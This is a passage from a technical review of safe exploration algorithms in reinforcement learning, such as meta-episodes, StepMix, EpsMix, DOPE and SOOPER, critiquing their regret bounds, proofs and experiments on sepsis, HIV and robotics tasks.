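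Choosing treatments at random in ICU-Sepsis also gives a survival rate of 0.78. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the records contain relatively few poor decisions, and that they kept only treatments that clinicians had used at least 20 times in a given state. If the learner picks any other treatment, the simulator uses the average effect of the treatments they kept. Exploration therefore looks much safer than it would be with real patients. Xu and colleagues' simulator is made from similar records and may have the same weakness, in which case it contains few of the disasters that a limit on exploration should prevent.

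Four runs are also too few to check the safety guarantee. The guarantee is that, with high probability, the limit holds in every episode of a run, so each run counts as one trial. Even if none of the four runs violated the limit, the failure rate could still be as high as 53 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that bound to 5 per cent would take 59 runs without a violation. The thousands of patients within a run can't be counted as separate trials, because they all depend on the same early data and estimates.

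Using few runs also makes estimates of average regret less precise. A 95 per cent confidence interval from four runs extends about 1.6 standard deviations to either side of the mean. It would extend 0.2 with the 100 runs that Garcelon and colleagues used for their inventory problem, and 0.06 with the 1,000 that Choudhary and colleagues used.

### Inventory

In the inventory task, a shop with room for five items decides at each step how many to order. Xu and colleagues gave the learner 1,500 warm-up episodes and compared it only with UCBVI. The learner's regret rises linearly at first and bends later.

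The regret curve is straight at first because the learner is cautious. Early on, uncertainty uses up the threshold within a few exploratory actions, so the baseline makes most of the decisions and each episode adds about the same amount of regret. The curve bends once the learner can explore for longer and the re-estimated baseline improves. CUCRL2 had the same slow start on the inventory problem of Garcelon and colleagues. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (2021) also found that CUCRL2 converged a little more slowly on this problem than the version without a limit, over 10,000 steps and 20 runs.

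The warm-up would not have prevented this under the published formula. It contains 30,000 decisions, and only 21 combinations of stock level and order fit in the shop. If the warm-up covered them evenly, each combination would be visited about 1,400 times. The bonus would still be at least 17, and an episode's total reward cannot exceed 20.

Explore-first regret in the corridor also begins as a straight line but never bends, so the bend in the inventory task shows that the learner did not get permanently stuck there. But the inventory task would probably not trap an explore-first learner either, because it has only six stock levels, and a large order followed by random demand can lead from any of them to most of the others within a step or two. The learner would meet nearly every situation before its budget ran low.

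The regret theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because a policy that never orders stays at zero stock forever. This matters little in practice, since any sensible baseline restocks. The result suggests that the method can work on some tasks that violate the theorem's assumptions, but the evidence is weak because the number of runs isn't stated.

### HIV

In the HIV simulator, a patient's state consists of six continuous variables, and the learner chooses among four actions at each of 200 steps. The learner treated 1,000 patients online, using neural networks instead of tables of counts. The equivalence argument depends on matching target states exactly, which the learner could not do because a continuous state almost never recurs exactly.

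The method reached returns between 3.72 and 3.84 million, depending on the setting. Conservative Q-learning, which learns from recorded data and gives low values to actions that the data don't support, reached 3.75 million. The ε-greedy learner, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one, reached 3.82 million. Both results fall within the method's range, which spans only about 3 per cent.

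Xu and colleagues give a ± range with each figure but never define it. With nine runs per method, a difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if it is at least about as large as the standard deviation between runs. The best setting leads ε-greedy by 0.02 million. If a range of ±0.01 million were a standard deviation, that lead would be significant. If it were a standard error, the standard deviation would be three times as large, 0.03 million, and the lead could easily be luck. The lead over conservative Q-learning is 0.09 million, which would be significant with a standard deviation of up to about 0.09 million.

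Even that comparison favours the method, because it uses the best of several settings, chosen after seeing the results. The table also reports maximum returns, which tend to be higher when returns vary more. If each maximum were the best of 1,000 single episodes, a learner that averages 3.70 million with a standard deviation of 0.03 million would score about 3.80 million, higher than one that gets 3.75 million every time. Because the method is meant to protect each patient, the worst episodes would be more informative than the best.

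The HIV figures suggest that exploring under the limit did not stop the learner from reaching roughly the same returns as its competitors, but they cannot be used to rank the methods.

### No later test

No independent replication seems to have appeared. Neither the proceedings page nor first author Wanqiao Xu's publication list, *Reinforcement Learning*, links to code for the paper. Xu has since published on subjects including posterior sampling (a way of exploring by acting on randomly drawn guesses about the environment), learning from language feedback and a software package for reinforcement learning. Judging by their titles, none of these later papers tests meta-episodes further. The closest later work, by Li and colleagues, tests StepMix and EpsMix, which do not build meta-episodes.

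Without released code, anyone replicating the experiments would have to guess the size of the bonus, because the published formula doesn't give it. They would also have to decide which step count the optimistic policy uses and whether the learner explores in the target state itself, because the paper's formulas are inconsistent with its argument on both points. Two faithful implementations could therefore explore different states.

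### The missing comparison

A direct test would run explore-first and meta-episodes on the same task with the same budget. But the two rules differ in how often they explore as well as where. An explore-first learner explores in every episode, while a learner using meta-episodes doesn't explore at all until it reaches the meta-episode's target.

In ICU-Sepsis this difference could be very large. Under the clinicians' policy an episode lasts 9.2 steps on average, and there are 713 conditions that are not end points. If visits were spread evenly, any one condition would turn up in about 1.3 per cent of patients, so the learner would wait an average of 77 patients to see it. A meta-episode of two pieces would then take 78 patients, and 50,000 patients would yield about 640 joined runs. The real wait should be shorter, because common conditions are also more likely to become targets. Still, explore-first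 could have the lower regret after 50,000 patients just because it had explored far more often, even with a lasting gap in its data.

The test therefore needs some additional learners:

| Learner | Where it explores | What it adds to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-first | From step 1 until the threshold | The rule suspected of bias |
| Meta-episodes | From step 1, then from each target state | The proposed correction |
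| Rationed explore-first | As explore-first, but in no more episodes than the meta-episode learner | Equal amounts of exploration |
| Random start | From a randomly chosen step until the threshold | Later exploration without joined runs |
| UCBVI | Everywhere | The coverage that the others should match |

The random-start learner is important because it needs no memory or waiting. If it covers late states as well as meta-episodes do, joining episodes adds complexity for little benefit.

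All five learners should start from the same warm-up data and learn from every step they record. A meta-episode learner that used only its joined runs could do worse than explore-first just because it had discarded most of its data. Every learner should use the same form of bonus, tuned with equal effort. CUCBVI could be added as a sixth learner, with α set to η/B so that it has the same limit on average loss as the others. For a baseline that earns B = 0.78 and a budget of η = 0.1, α is about 0.13.

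The corridor is a good first task because the correct result is known. With a worthless door, explore-first regret should rise by 0.6 per episode indefinitely, while the meta-episode learner's regret should level off after about 275 episodes. A program that doesn't reproduce this has an error. ICU-Sepsis can then be used to test whether the bias also matters in a task that wasn't designed to produce it. It may not, because simulated patients start in many different conditions, including some that other patients reach only late in an episode.

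The budget must be small enough to interrupt exploration. In ICU-Sepsis, random treatment over about 9.5 steps lowers the survival rate by 0.10 compared with the best policy, or roughly 0.011 per step. Once the baseline is close to optimal, a learner exploring at random with a budget of 0.1 would pass its threshold of 0.05 after about five steps, halfway through a typical episode. With a budget of 0.3, it would seldom pass its threshold, so explore-first and meta-episodes would behave almost identically. Budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 should cover the range where the two methods differ.

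Death and survival end an episode in this simulator, so they should also end a joined run, even if it has fewer than H steps. Otherwise the learner would search for a patient whose treatment could continue after death.

Because the simulator's probabilities are known, the researchers can measure four quantities more accurately than a hospital could:

- **Coverage.** For each optimistic policy, they can compute how often an uninterrupted run would visit each combination of state and step, counting steps along the joined run. They then compare these shares with the learner's exploratory visits, add up the absolute differences and halve the sum. The result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. In the corridor, explore-first scores 0.6 and meta-episodes score 0.
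- **Episodes per meta-episode.** This should be recorded over time and broken down by target state, since one rare target could account for most of the waiting.
- **Regret.** Adding up V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the decisions gives the expected loss without the noise of which patients happened to survive.
- **Violations.** The true values of whichever baseline was in force show whether the real deficit exceeded η, as well as the learner's own estimate of it. The count should include both the share of patients affected and the share of runs with any violation.

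An experiment of 50,000 patients may be too short. Choudhary and colleagues ran five common algorithms for 500,000 episodes each, and the four that ended clearly above the random policy took about 240,000 to 390,000 episodes to settle. A learner that builds a model of the transitions, as UCBVI does, might be quicker. Using the same random seeds for every learner would reduce noise in the comparison, and at least 59 runs would support a claim about safety.

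The result could also depend on how the researchers turned patient records into a task. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The ranking of algorithms changed with the measure and the definition of the task, and random treatment sometimes did better than the algorithms. The test should therefore include a learner that acts at random and repeat the comparison with a different reward or a different grouping of conditions.

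The case for meta-episodes would be strong if they covered late states better and had lower regret than both rationed explore-first and random-start exploration. If explore-first covered late states almost as well as meta-episodes and had lower regret, waiting for target states would do more harm than the bias it removes, at least for patients like these.

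## Alternatives that mix the baseline and optimistic policies

A meta-episode learner may wait a long time for its target state to come up again, and if it never does, the learner stops exploring. Li and colleagues avoid the wait by deciding before each episode how much of that episode the optimistic policy will control. They require every episode to have an expected reward of at least γ = B − κ. To check whether a policy meets this limit, the learner calculates the policy's *guaranteed value*, the lowest expected reward consistent with the data so far, much as CUCBVI does.

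### StepMix: the baseline goes first

StepMix builds H + 1 candidate policies before each episode. Candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, so candidate 0 is the optimistic policy and candidate H is the baseline. The learner then finds the smallest h whose guaranteed value is at least γ.

If h is 0, the optimistic policy runs for the whole episode. If no candidate reaches the threshold, the baseline does. In all other cases, the learner mixes candidate h with candidate h − 1, which explores for one more step but falls short of γ. With L for the guaranteed values, candidate h − 1 gets the probability

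ρ = (L_h − γ) / (L_h − L_{h−1}).

Suppose an episode has three steps and γ is 2.2. Candidate 1 has a guaranteed value of 2.1 and candidate 2 has 2.3, so ρ = (2.2 − 2.1)/(2.3 − 2.1) = 0.5. The baseline acts at step 1, the optimistic policy acts at step 3, and a coin toss decides which of the two acts at step 2. The average guaranteed value is then 2.2, which equals γ.

Mixing the policies keeps the learner from getting stuck. If it always played candidate 2, the baseline would make every decision at step 2. The learner might then never try the optimistic action there, and candidate 1's guaranteed value would stay at 2.1. With the coin toss, half of the episodes supply the missing data. As the guaranteed values rise, h falls, and exploration begins earlier in the episode.

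### EpsMix: one coin toss per episode

EpsMix needs only the baseline and the optimistic policy. If the optimistic policy's guaranteed value is below γ and the baseline's is not, the learner tosses a weighted coin before the episode and follows the chosen policy throughout. The optimistic policy gets the probability

ρ = (L_baseline − γ) / (L_baseline − L_optimistic).

With guaranteed values of 2.4 for the baseline and 1.0 for the optimistic policy, and γ = 2.2, ρ is 0.2/1.4, so the learner explores in one episode out of seven. This share grows as more data raises the optimistic policy's guaranteed value. It is one in twelve when that value is 0 and two in five when it is 1.9. Once the value reaches 2.2, the learner explores in every episode.

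Li and colleagues call EpsMix less conservative than StepMix because the policy selected by the coin toss may fall below the threshold. The limit protects patients only on average over the toss. In the example, a patient selected for exploration has a guaranteed value of only 1.0. Every patient does face the same odds before the toss, which may seem fairer than CUCBVI's rule of exploring whenever the savings allow it.

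StepMix has the same weakness, usually in a milder form. Its two candidates differ at a single step, so tossing the coin at that step has the same effect as tossing it before the episode. Li and colleagues prove that the mixture's value, and how often it visits each state, are weighted averages of the same quantities for the two candidates. Half of the patients in the StepMix example therefore get a policy with a guaranteed value of 2.1, which is 0.1 below the threshold, compared with 1.2 below for the patient selected by EpsMix. The shortfall under StepMix can also be large if a single decision matters a great deal.

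### Which states each method explores

The corridor shows how the methods differ in coverage. The baseline earns 1.0 per episode there, and walking to the door earns nothing if the door is worthless. Suppose κ is 0.1, so γ is 0.9, and the learner knows every value except the door's. The optimistic policy then has a guaranteed value of 0, and EpsMix plays it in one episode in ten.

StepMix can also reach the door with a smaller loss. One candidate policy lets the baseline make only the first move, then follows the optimistic policy. In 10 per cent of episodes, the baseline drifts into the second corridor state, and the optimistic policy walks on and opens the door, at a loss of at most 0.4. If there is nothing else to decide outside the corridor, the average loss over all episodes is at most 0.04, so this candidate has a guaranteed value of 0.96. StepMix mixes it with the full optimistic policy,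 which gets a probability of 0.06/0.96, or about 6 per cent.

The table gives the resulting rates per 1,000 episodes while the learner still favors opening the door. Explore-first and meta-episodes use the same budget as before, η = 0.8, and the losses assume that the door is worthless.

| Method | Walks on from the start | Opens the door | Average loss per episode | Largest loss for one person |
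|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-first | 1,000 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Meta-episodes | 91 | 91 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| EpsMix | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| StepMix | 63 | 156 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

EpsMix runs the optimistic policy less often but always for a whole episode, so its exploratory episodes have no coverage bias. Meta-episodes give equally balanced coverage at nearly the same average loss, and under them no one loses more than 0.6.

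StepMix favours late states, the opposite of explore-first, so it is the fastest of the four to learn about the door. It opens the door 25 times in about 160 episodes and loses 16 in total. EpsMix takes 250 episodes to do the same and meta-episodes take 275, with a loss of 25 each. In a longer task, however, StepMix may begin with h close to H. The learner then explores only the last few steps, and only from states that the baseline reaches. It cannot explore any part of the task that requires an unusual first move until h has fallen.

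StepMix has an advantage here only because the baseline sometimes drifts into the corridor. If it never did, StepMix and EpsMix would each open the door in 100 of 1,000 episodes, always after walking there from the start. The meta-episode learner would break off in the second corridor state and never resume. StepMix and EpsMix therefore don't need the ergodicity assumption, and they also allow transition probabilities to differ from step to step.

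Protecting each person conflicts with avoiding coverage bias. An uninterrupted walk to a worthless door incurs a loss of 1.0, so no episode with a budget of 0.8 can contain one. To collect the same mix of data as uninterrupted runs, a learner has to either let some people bear the full loss, as EpsMix does, or assemble each run from several people's episodes, as meta-episodes do.

### How long the caution lasts

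StepMix's bias towards late states is temporary because its candidate policies follow the baseline first. With perfect knowledge, every candidate would be worth at least as much as the baseline, whose value is γ + κ. But whenever StepMix doesn't run the optimistic policy in full, the policy it plays has a guaranteed value of at most γ, so uncertainty must account for a difference of at least κ.

Li and colleagues bound this uncertainty by a sum of bonuses along the learner's path, as in the regret proof for UCBVI. Over n cautious episodes, the main part of the sum is at most C√n, where C² is proportional to H³SA. Since the sum must be at least κn, the main part alone would limit n to C²/κ², and a smaller part of the bonus adds a term proportional to H³S²A/κ to this limit. All other episodes are complete runs of the optimistic policy.

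With high probability, the regret over K episodes is therefore at most of the order of

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SA · Δ · (1/κ² + S/κ),

ignoring logarithms, where Δ is again the baseline's shortfall from the best policy. The first two terms are the regret from learning without a limit, and the last is the cost of caution. EpsMix has the same bound.

Li and colleagues leave out S/κ when they compare this bound with others, but it can be the larger term. For the hospital with 50 states, if κ = 0.5, then 1/κ² is 4 and S/κ is 100. If Δ = 1, including S/κ raises the regret added by caution from three times the Yang lower bound to 78 times.

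The constants are also enormous. The appendix bounds the number of cautious episodes by

(4608e²⁶/κ² + 2688e¹³S/κ) · H³SA · ln²(K + 1),

and 4608e²⁶ is about 9 × 10¹⁴. For a task with five states, five actions and three steps, the bound exceeds 10¹⁶ episodes whatever the value of κ. Li and colleagues used tasks of this size in their simulations, and both algorithms reached the optimal policy far sooner.

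### Small random tasks

Those simulations used random rewards and transitions, with ten runs per setting. The baseline chose better actions more often but not always. StepMix and EpsMix followed it at first, then moved away from it and converged on the optimal policy without breaking the limit, EpsMix slightly sooner. An optimistic learner with no limit also found the optimal policy, but its performance fell below the threshold in early episodes. A higher threshold delayed StepMix and EpsMix, and a better baseline improved their results throughout.

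Ten runs without a violation are still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent of runs. The tasks also provide little evidence about coverage, because nearly any action in a randomly generated task can lead to any state, and a three-step episode has almost no late part to neglect. Testing whether favouring late states, as StepMix does, helps or delays learning would require a corridor-like task.

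### Learning the baseline from records

A hospital may have thousands of treatment records but no written rule that reproduces its doctors' decisions. Li and colleagues show how to extract a baseline from such records. Their method splits the records at random into H groups, one for each step, and estimates each step's transitions from its own group. It then plans backwards, subtracting a bonus for uncertainty, and passes the resulting policy to StepMix or EpsMix.

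The learned policy may be worse than the doctors' own. If the doctors' expected reward exceeds γ by m, the method needs records of the order of H⁵SA/m² patients for the learned policy to keep at least half of this margin with high probability. For example, if the doctors' expected reward is 2.6 and γ is 2.2, the learned baseline's expected reward is then at least 2.4. But the margin in the guarantee falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which makes the 1/κ² factor in the regret added by caution four times as large.

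For the hospital with 50 states, four actions and ten steps, H⁵SA/m² is 20 million patients when m = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Li and colleagues' experiment used 5,000 and 8,000 recorded episodes. The total reward couldn't exceed 3 and the threshold was 2.2, so m was at most 0.8, and the theorem would require at least 150,000 episodes even without its logarithms and an unspecified constant. Both algorithms still performed about as well as when given a baseline. With the larger dataset, they started from a better policy and converged faster, but that dataset also came from the better of two policies, so the improvement may not be due to its size.

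### Limits on something other than reward

StepMix and EpsMix apply only when the limit is on the reward. A hospital might instead want to maximise survival while limiting the expected total dose of a drug. This problem is a *constrained* Markov decision process, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay below a limit τ.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes the OptPess-LP algorithm for this problem. The learner starts with a safe policy whose expected cost, c⁰, is known and below the limit τ. It follows this policy until a high estimate of the policy's cost falls below (τ + c⁰)/2, the midpoint between c⁰ and τ. From then on, it uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose high cost estimate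 is within τ.

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives a bonus for uncertain rewards and adds a second form of optimism by planning with the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow. This offsets some of the caution about costs. The algorithm first follows the baseline for a set number of episodes, of the order of S²AH⁴/κ², where κ is now the gap between the baseline's cost and the limit. For the hospital with κ = 1, that is 100 million patients, ignoring constants and logarithms.

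The next table compares the parts of the regret bounds that grow with K. The last column uses the hospital's figures with κ = 0.5 and again ignores constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Growing part of the bound | Size relative to StepMix |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | √(H⁶S³AK) / κ | About 3,200 |
| DOPE | √(H⁶S²AK) / κ | About 450 |
| StepMix and EpsMix | √(H³SAK) | 1 |

A limit on reward is easier to handle than a limit on a separate cost because the best policy earns at least as much as the baseline, so it clears γ by at least κ. The learner can run it once the uncertainty about its reward is below κ. When the limit is on a separate cost, the best permitted policy may use the whole allowance. Any remaining uncertainty about its cost then rules it out, so the learner has to run a policy with a slightly lower cost in every episode. This is why κ divides the growing part of the bounds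 for OptPess-LP and DOPE.

Li and colleagues also ran DOPE on the small random task where OptPess-LP never left the baseline, defining the cost as 1 minus the reward. DOPE began exploring before StepMix and EpsMix but ended with much higher regret because it explored less efficiently.

OptPess-LP stayed on the baseline because the penalties it adds to estimated costs shrink slowly. If γ is 2.2 and the baseline earns 2.4, the cost limit is 0.8, the baseline's cost is 0.6 and the midpoint between them is 0.7. The penalty at each step is (1 + HS)√(Z/N), where N is the number of visits to the state-action pair at that step, Z is a logarithm, and 1 + HS is 13 for this task's four states and three steps. With δ = 0.05, the three penalties together fall below 0.1, the gap between the baseline's cost and the midpoint, only after about 3.9 million episodes, even if every episode follows the same path.

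Bura and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their own tests, with results averaged over 20 runs. In one test, a wireless station sent video to a device that could store up to 20 packets. A fast service delivered packets more reliably than a slow one, but the learner could use it at most five times in ten steps, on average. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then flattened, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly. Regret flattened soonest for an algorithm without safe exploration, but that algorithm repeatedly broke the limit. DOPE did only moderately better with a less cautious baseline.

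Liu and colleagues also cover the case where a safe policy exists but the learner doesn't know one. Their second algorithm keeps the total violation below a fixed bound, no matter how many episodes it runs. But episodes under the safety limit can offset episodes over it in this total, so the bound doesn't protect the first patients.

### Tasks with too many states to count

All these algorithms keep separate counts for each state, which is impractical when there are millions of states. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, replace the counts with d known features of each state-action pair and assume that the transition probabilities, rewards and safety values are all linear in these features. Data about one state then also help predict others.

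Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, gives each action a score and chooses actions with higher scores more often. The score is the action's optimistic reward, with an extra bonus for uncertainty, plus λ times a pessimistic estimate of its safety value. A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. Before each episode, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether the policy with the largest permitted λ meets the limit under pessimistic estimates. If not, it plays the known safe policy for the whole episode.
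2. Otherwise, it checks the policy with λ = 0 and plays that policy if it meets the limit.
3. If only the cautious policy passes, the learner repeatedly halves the range between the two values of λ until it finds a small λ that still meets the limit.

The search in step 3 takes a number of checks roughly proportional to H. According to Kitamura and colleagues, the computation for the best earlier algorithm for linear tasks grows as Kᴴ, which is 10⁴⁰ for 10,000 episodes of ten steps, and the algorithm still broke the limit. In their simulations, OPSE-LCMDP had no violations and its regret flattened. DOPE also kept to the limit, but it works only in small state spaces.

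If the safe policy clears the limit by ξ, the regret bound is of the order of

H²√(d³K) + d³H⁴/ξ² + (H⁴/ξ)√(d⁵K).

With ten features, ten steps and ξ = 1, the last term alone exceeds the largest possible regret until K reaches about 10¹¹. Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can have a bound whose growing part is not divided by ξ. StepMix has such a bound, but only for small tasks where the limit is on the reward.

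OPSE-LCMDP chooses one policy for the whole episode, so it never switches from exploring to the baseline partway through. Its coverage can still differ from an unrestricted optimistic policy's, because a positive λ steers the learner away from actions whose safety is uncertain.

The proof allows only one limit at a time and assumes, as Li and colleagues do, that every episode starts in the same state. A hospital can satisfy this assumption by treating each patient's condition on admission as the result of a random first step. But the limit then applies to the average over all admissions, so patients who arrive in one condition could lose more than the limit allows if others lose less.

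## What to do when the same state never recurs

A meta-episode learner resumes exploring only when a later episode reaches exactly the state where it stopped. If each patient's state is recorded as one of 50 conditions, this happens regularly. If the state contains several blood measurements to two decimal places, hardly any two patients match, and the learner follows the baseline almost forever. The designer can let the learner resume in a similar state, give up on resuming, steer the learner back to the state where it stopped, or use an agent that remembers earlier episodes. Each choice changes which states the learner explores.

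### Resuming in a similar state

Xu and colleagues used approximate matching for their HIV simulator, where a patient's state consists of six concentrations measured every five days. The learner resumes when the current state is within "a small distance" of the target. Both value estimates are produced by neural networks. Conservative Q-learning gives the low one, Q⁻, and deep Q-learning with an exploration bonus gives the high one, V⁺.

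Xu and colleagues don't give the distance they used, though it largely determines how long the learner waits for a match. Suppose each measurement runs from 0 to 1, the baseline's patients are spread evenly over that range, and a state matches if all six measurements are within ε of the target's. A state then matches with probability (2ε)⁶. An episode has 200 steps, and each counts in the table as an independent chance of a match.

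| Threshold ε | Chance that a state matches | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 in 244 | 2 episodes |
| 0.15 | 1 in 1,372 | 7 episodes |
| 0.10 | 1 in 15,625 | 79 episodes |
| 0.05 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5,000 episodes |

The HIV test had 1,000 online patients, so with a threshold of 0.05 the learner would have an 18 per cent chance of resuming at least once. With a threshold of 0.20 it resumes almost immediately, but the new patient may differ from the old one by a fifth of the full range in every measurement. Real patients cluster around the course that the baseline usually produces, so waits are shorter for targets near that course and much longer for others.

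A looser threshold makes the joined run less faithful to an uninterrupted one. Suppose moving a state by a distance ε changes the optimistic policy's remaining expected reward by at most Lε. Each join then shifts the expected total by at most Lε, so J joins shift it by at most JLε. With L = 2, ε = 0.1 and three joins, the error is at most 0.6. This bound is useful only if values change smoothly. If a drug works above a certain concentration and fails just below it, L is very large and even a close match can join two quite different patients.

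The error at each join also tends to pull the run back towards states that the baseline already visits, so the learner explores unusual states less than it would in an uninterrupted run. This happens because the learner resumes at the first match, which is usually at the edge of the permitted region, on the side from which the baseline's patients arrive. Even if matches were spread evenly over the region, only one in 64 would be within half the threshold of the target, because halving six distances divides the volume by 2⁶.

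In the corridor, too large a threshold can undo the method completely. If each step counts as a distance of 1, the learner breaks off at a distance of 2 from the start, in the second corridor state. With a threshold of 2 or more, the starting state of the next episode already counts as a match, so the learner explores from step 1 again. It never gets past the second corridor state, just as under the explore-first rule, even though the meta-episodes in its log finish quickly. The threshold must be smaller than the distance the learner covers during a single piece. If the budget allows only very short pieces, a threshold small enough to prevent this problem may be too small for the learner ever to find a match.

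No theorem covers this version, which Xu and colleagues call "purely empirical". The networks' estimates of V⁺ and Q⁻ are not guaranteed to be valid bounds, so this version loses both the safety guarantee and the regret guarantee. In the original tracker, V⁺ must be a high estimate of the baseline's value, but deep Q-learning normally estimates the value of the best policy. If the HIV learner used the standard method, its deficit would grow faster than necessary and its pieces would be shorter.

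A designer can also group similar states in advance. The 750 conditions in the sepsis task are clusters of patient records, so "exact" matching there already treats different patients as equivalent. Clustering lets the learner use tables, but the Markov assumption then has to hold for the clusters. A designer can check this by comparing whether patients who enter a cluster from different previous clusters have the same outcomes under the same treatment.

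For future work, Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between states by the similarity of their linear features. This would suit the tasks that Kitamura and colleagues study, where transitions and rewards are linear in known features. If two states have the same features for every action, they have the same rewards and transition probabilities, so the learner can resume in either. If the features differ slightly, the probabilities differ by a proportionally small amount. The threshold would then limit the error itself, although the learner would still have to wait for a match.

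### Letting the safe policy keep control

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do without resumption. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a *policy prior*, a cautious policy obtained from a simulator or from old records. Each episode has a budget d for expected total cost, where a cost might be a collision and later costs count for less. Before each action, the learner checks whether

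c + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d.

Here c is the cost so far and γ is the discount factor. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a now and following the prior afterwards. If the condition holds, the learner takes its exploratory action. Otherwise, it follows the prior until the end of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10, discounting is negligible and the cost so far is 4. If the next action and the prior's driving afterwards would add at most 5, the total stays within budget at 9 and the learner goes ahead. If the cost so far is then 5 and the next action could add another 5.5, the total could reach 10.5, so the prior takes over. Because the check includes the action's own consequences, SOOPER doesn't have to reserve half of its budget, unlike the meta-episode learner.

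#### How planning treats the cut-off

The explore-first learner keeps setting out for the door because its plan doesn't account for the interruption. SOOPER plans in a learned model of the environment, where an episode ends as soon as the check would fail. The model then gives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would collect from there. A plan that triggers the fallback therefore gets credit only for what the prior can still achieve.

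The same idea would reduce the corridor learner's losses. If the learner walks on, the baseline takes over in the second corridor state and earns 0.4. Turning off at the start earns 1.0, so a learner that planned for the cut-off would turn off immediately. Over 1,000 episodes, its regret would be 0 if the door is worthless and 1,000 if it is worth 2, compared with 600 and 1,600 for explore-first. It would still never open the door, so the gap in coverage would remain.

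SOOPER's planning objective also includes a bonus for visiting states and actions the model is uncertain about. Earlier methods often began by exploring without regard to reward, to enlarge the set of policies known to be safe, and pursued the task only afterward. SOOPER explores and pursues the task with one objective, so Wendl and colleagues can bound the regret over all episodes instead of judging only the final policy.

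#### What the proofs cover

Theorem 1 states that expected cost stays within d in every episode with high probability. The proof assumes that the prior keeps control once it has taken over. The printed algorithm instead repeats the check at every step, so exploration can resume whenever the check passes again. A programmer has to add a rule that keeps the prior in control.

The proof also has a gap when transitions are random, because the check uses the cost that has actually occurred. Suppose the budget is 10 and an exploratory action has an expected total cost of 9.8. Half the time the result is good and the prior could finish with a total of 7.8. Otherwise the total will be 11.8. After the good result, the learner can explore again, which may raise the expected total to 9.9. After the bad result, the prior takes over, but the total is still 11.8. The average is (9.9 + 11.8)/2 = 10.85,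 which is over the budget even though every exploratory action passed the check. The proof handles continued exploration and fallback separately and doesn't cover a step after which some runs keep exploring and others fall back to the prior.

The reward deficit of Xu and colleagues avoids this problem because it sums expected losses, so lucky outcomes never restore the budget. SOOPER could do the same if it started with the prior's expected cost for the whole episode, added the expected increase from each exploratory action, and stopped exploring before the sum reached d.

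The second theorem applies even when no state recurs, because each observation also provides information about nearby states. Its assumptions include smooth dynamics and Gaussian noise. It bounds regret over N episodes by a constant times Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ is the *information gain*, a measure of how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. The bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. That root is about 3.7 for 10,000 episodes, so even ignoring constants, the bound is uninformative unless the dynamics are very easy to learn.

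Coverage at the cut-off has to come from the prior itself. The learner needs data on the actions that its check forbids, or it would never find out that some of them are safe. Wendl and colleagues assume that the prior chooses actions at random around a preferred value, with standard deviation σ, so it occasionally tries the forbidden actions. Lemma 7 uses this to show that the uncertainty about what follows the optimal action is at most C times the average uncertainty about what follows the prior's actions. For a single control that ranges from −1 to 1, and an optimal policy whose probability density never exceeds 1, C depends on σ as follows:

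| Standard deviation of the prior's actions | C |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 3,700 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 × 10²¹ |

A prior gives useful coverage if it varies its actions widely, and almost none if it nearly always does the same thing. For a deterministic prior, such as the corridor baseline that always turns off, C is infinite. Hospitals would face an awkward choice, since randomly varying the trusted treatment is itself a form of exploration.

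Even with a varied prior, SOOPER can't explore every part of a task. The regret theorem assumes that from every state the prior costs no more than the optimal policy. When the cost is lost reward, the prior would then already be optimal, leaving nothing to learn. Without this assumption, Wendl and colleagues say, SOOPER converges to the best policy among those that always leave the prior enough budget to take over. As the model improves, the prior takes over later, as in the milder corridor, where true losses were small. But if the true cost of reaching a state is too high, SOOPER never explores it.

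#### What the experiments measured

Wendl and colleagues trained priors on five simulated control tasks with altered dynamics, then continued learning with the true dynamics, using five random seeds per experiment. They recorded the highest cost during training and the final improvement over the prior. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks. It matched or outperformed the other methods that stayed within the limit, including SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also ends planned episodes when its backup policy takes over. SOOPER also worked with camera images instead of exact positions, and with a prior trained on two million recorded steps.

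The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. By the end of training, its reward was about twice the prior's, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout in all five seeds. With so few seeds, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent of training runs, at 95 per cent confidence. In the simulations, each cost was usually an average over 128 episodes, so the results don't show how often single episodes went over the limit.

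Wendl and colleagues tested the planned cut-off by removing it from the model. Without it, the learner kept incurring high costs on two tasks because it received no signal that its plans triggered the fallback. With the cut-off, the prior took over less and less often. This is good for performance, but it doesn't show whether the learner covered more states. The learner may have become certain enough to go further, or it may have learned to avoid states where the prior would intervene. A record of which states it visited at each step would distinguish the two.

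### Returning first and exploring afterwards

Research on video games had already produced a more active solution to interrupted exploration. In 2019 Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced Go-Explore for games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make many correct moves before earning any points. Ordinary learners tended to lose track of promising places they had found, or failed to return to them because they kept exploring on the way.

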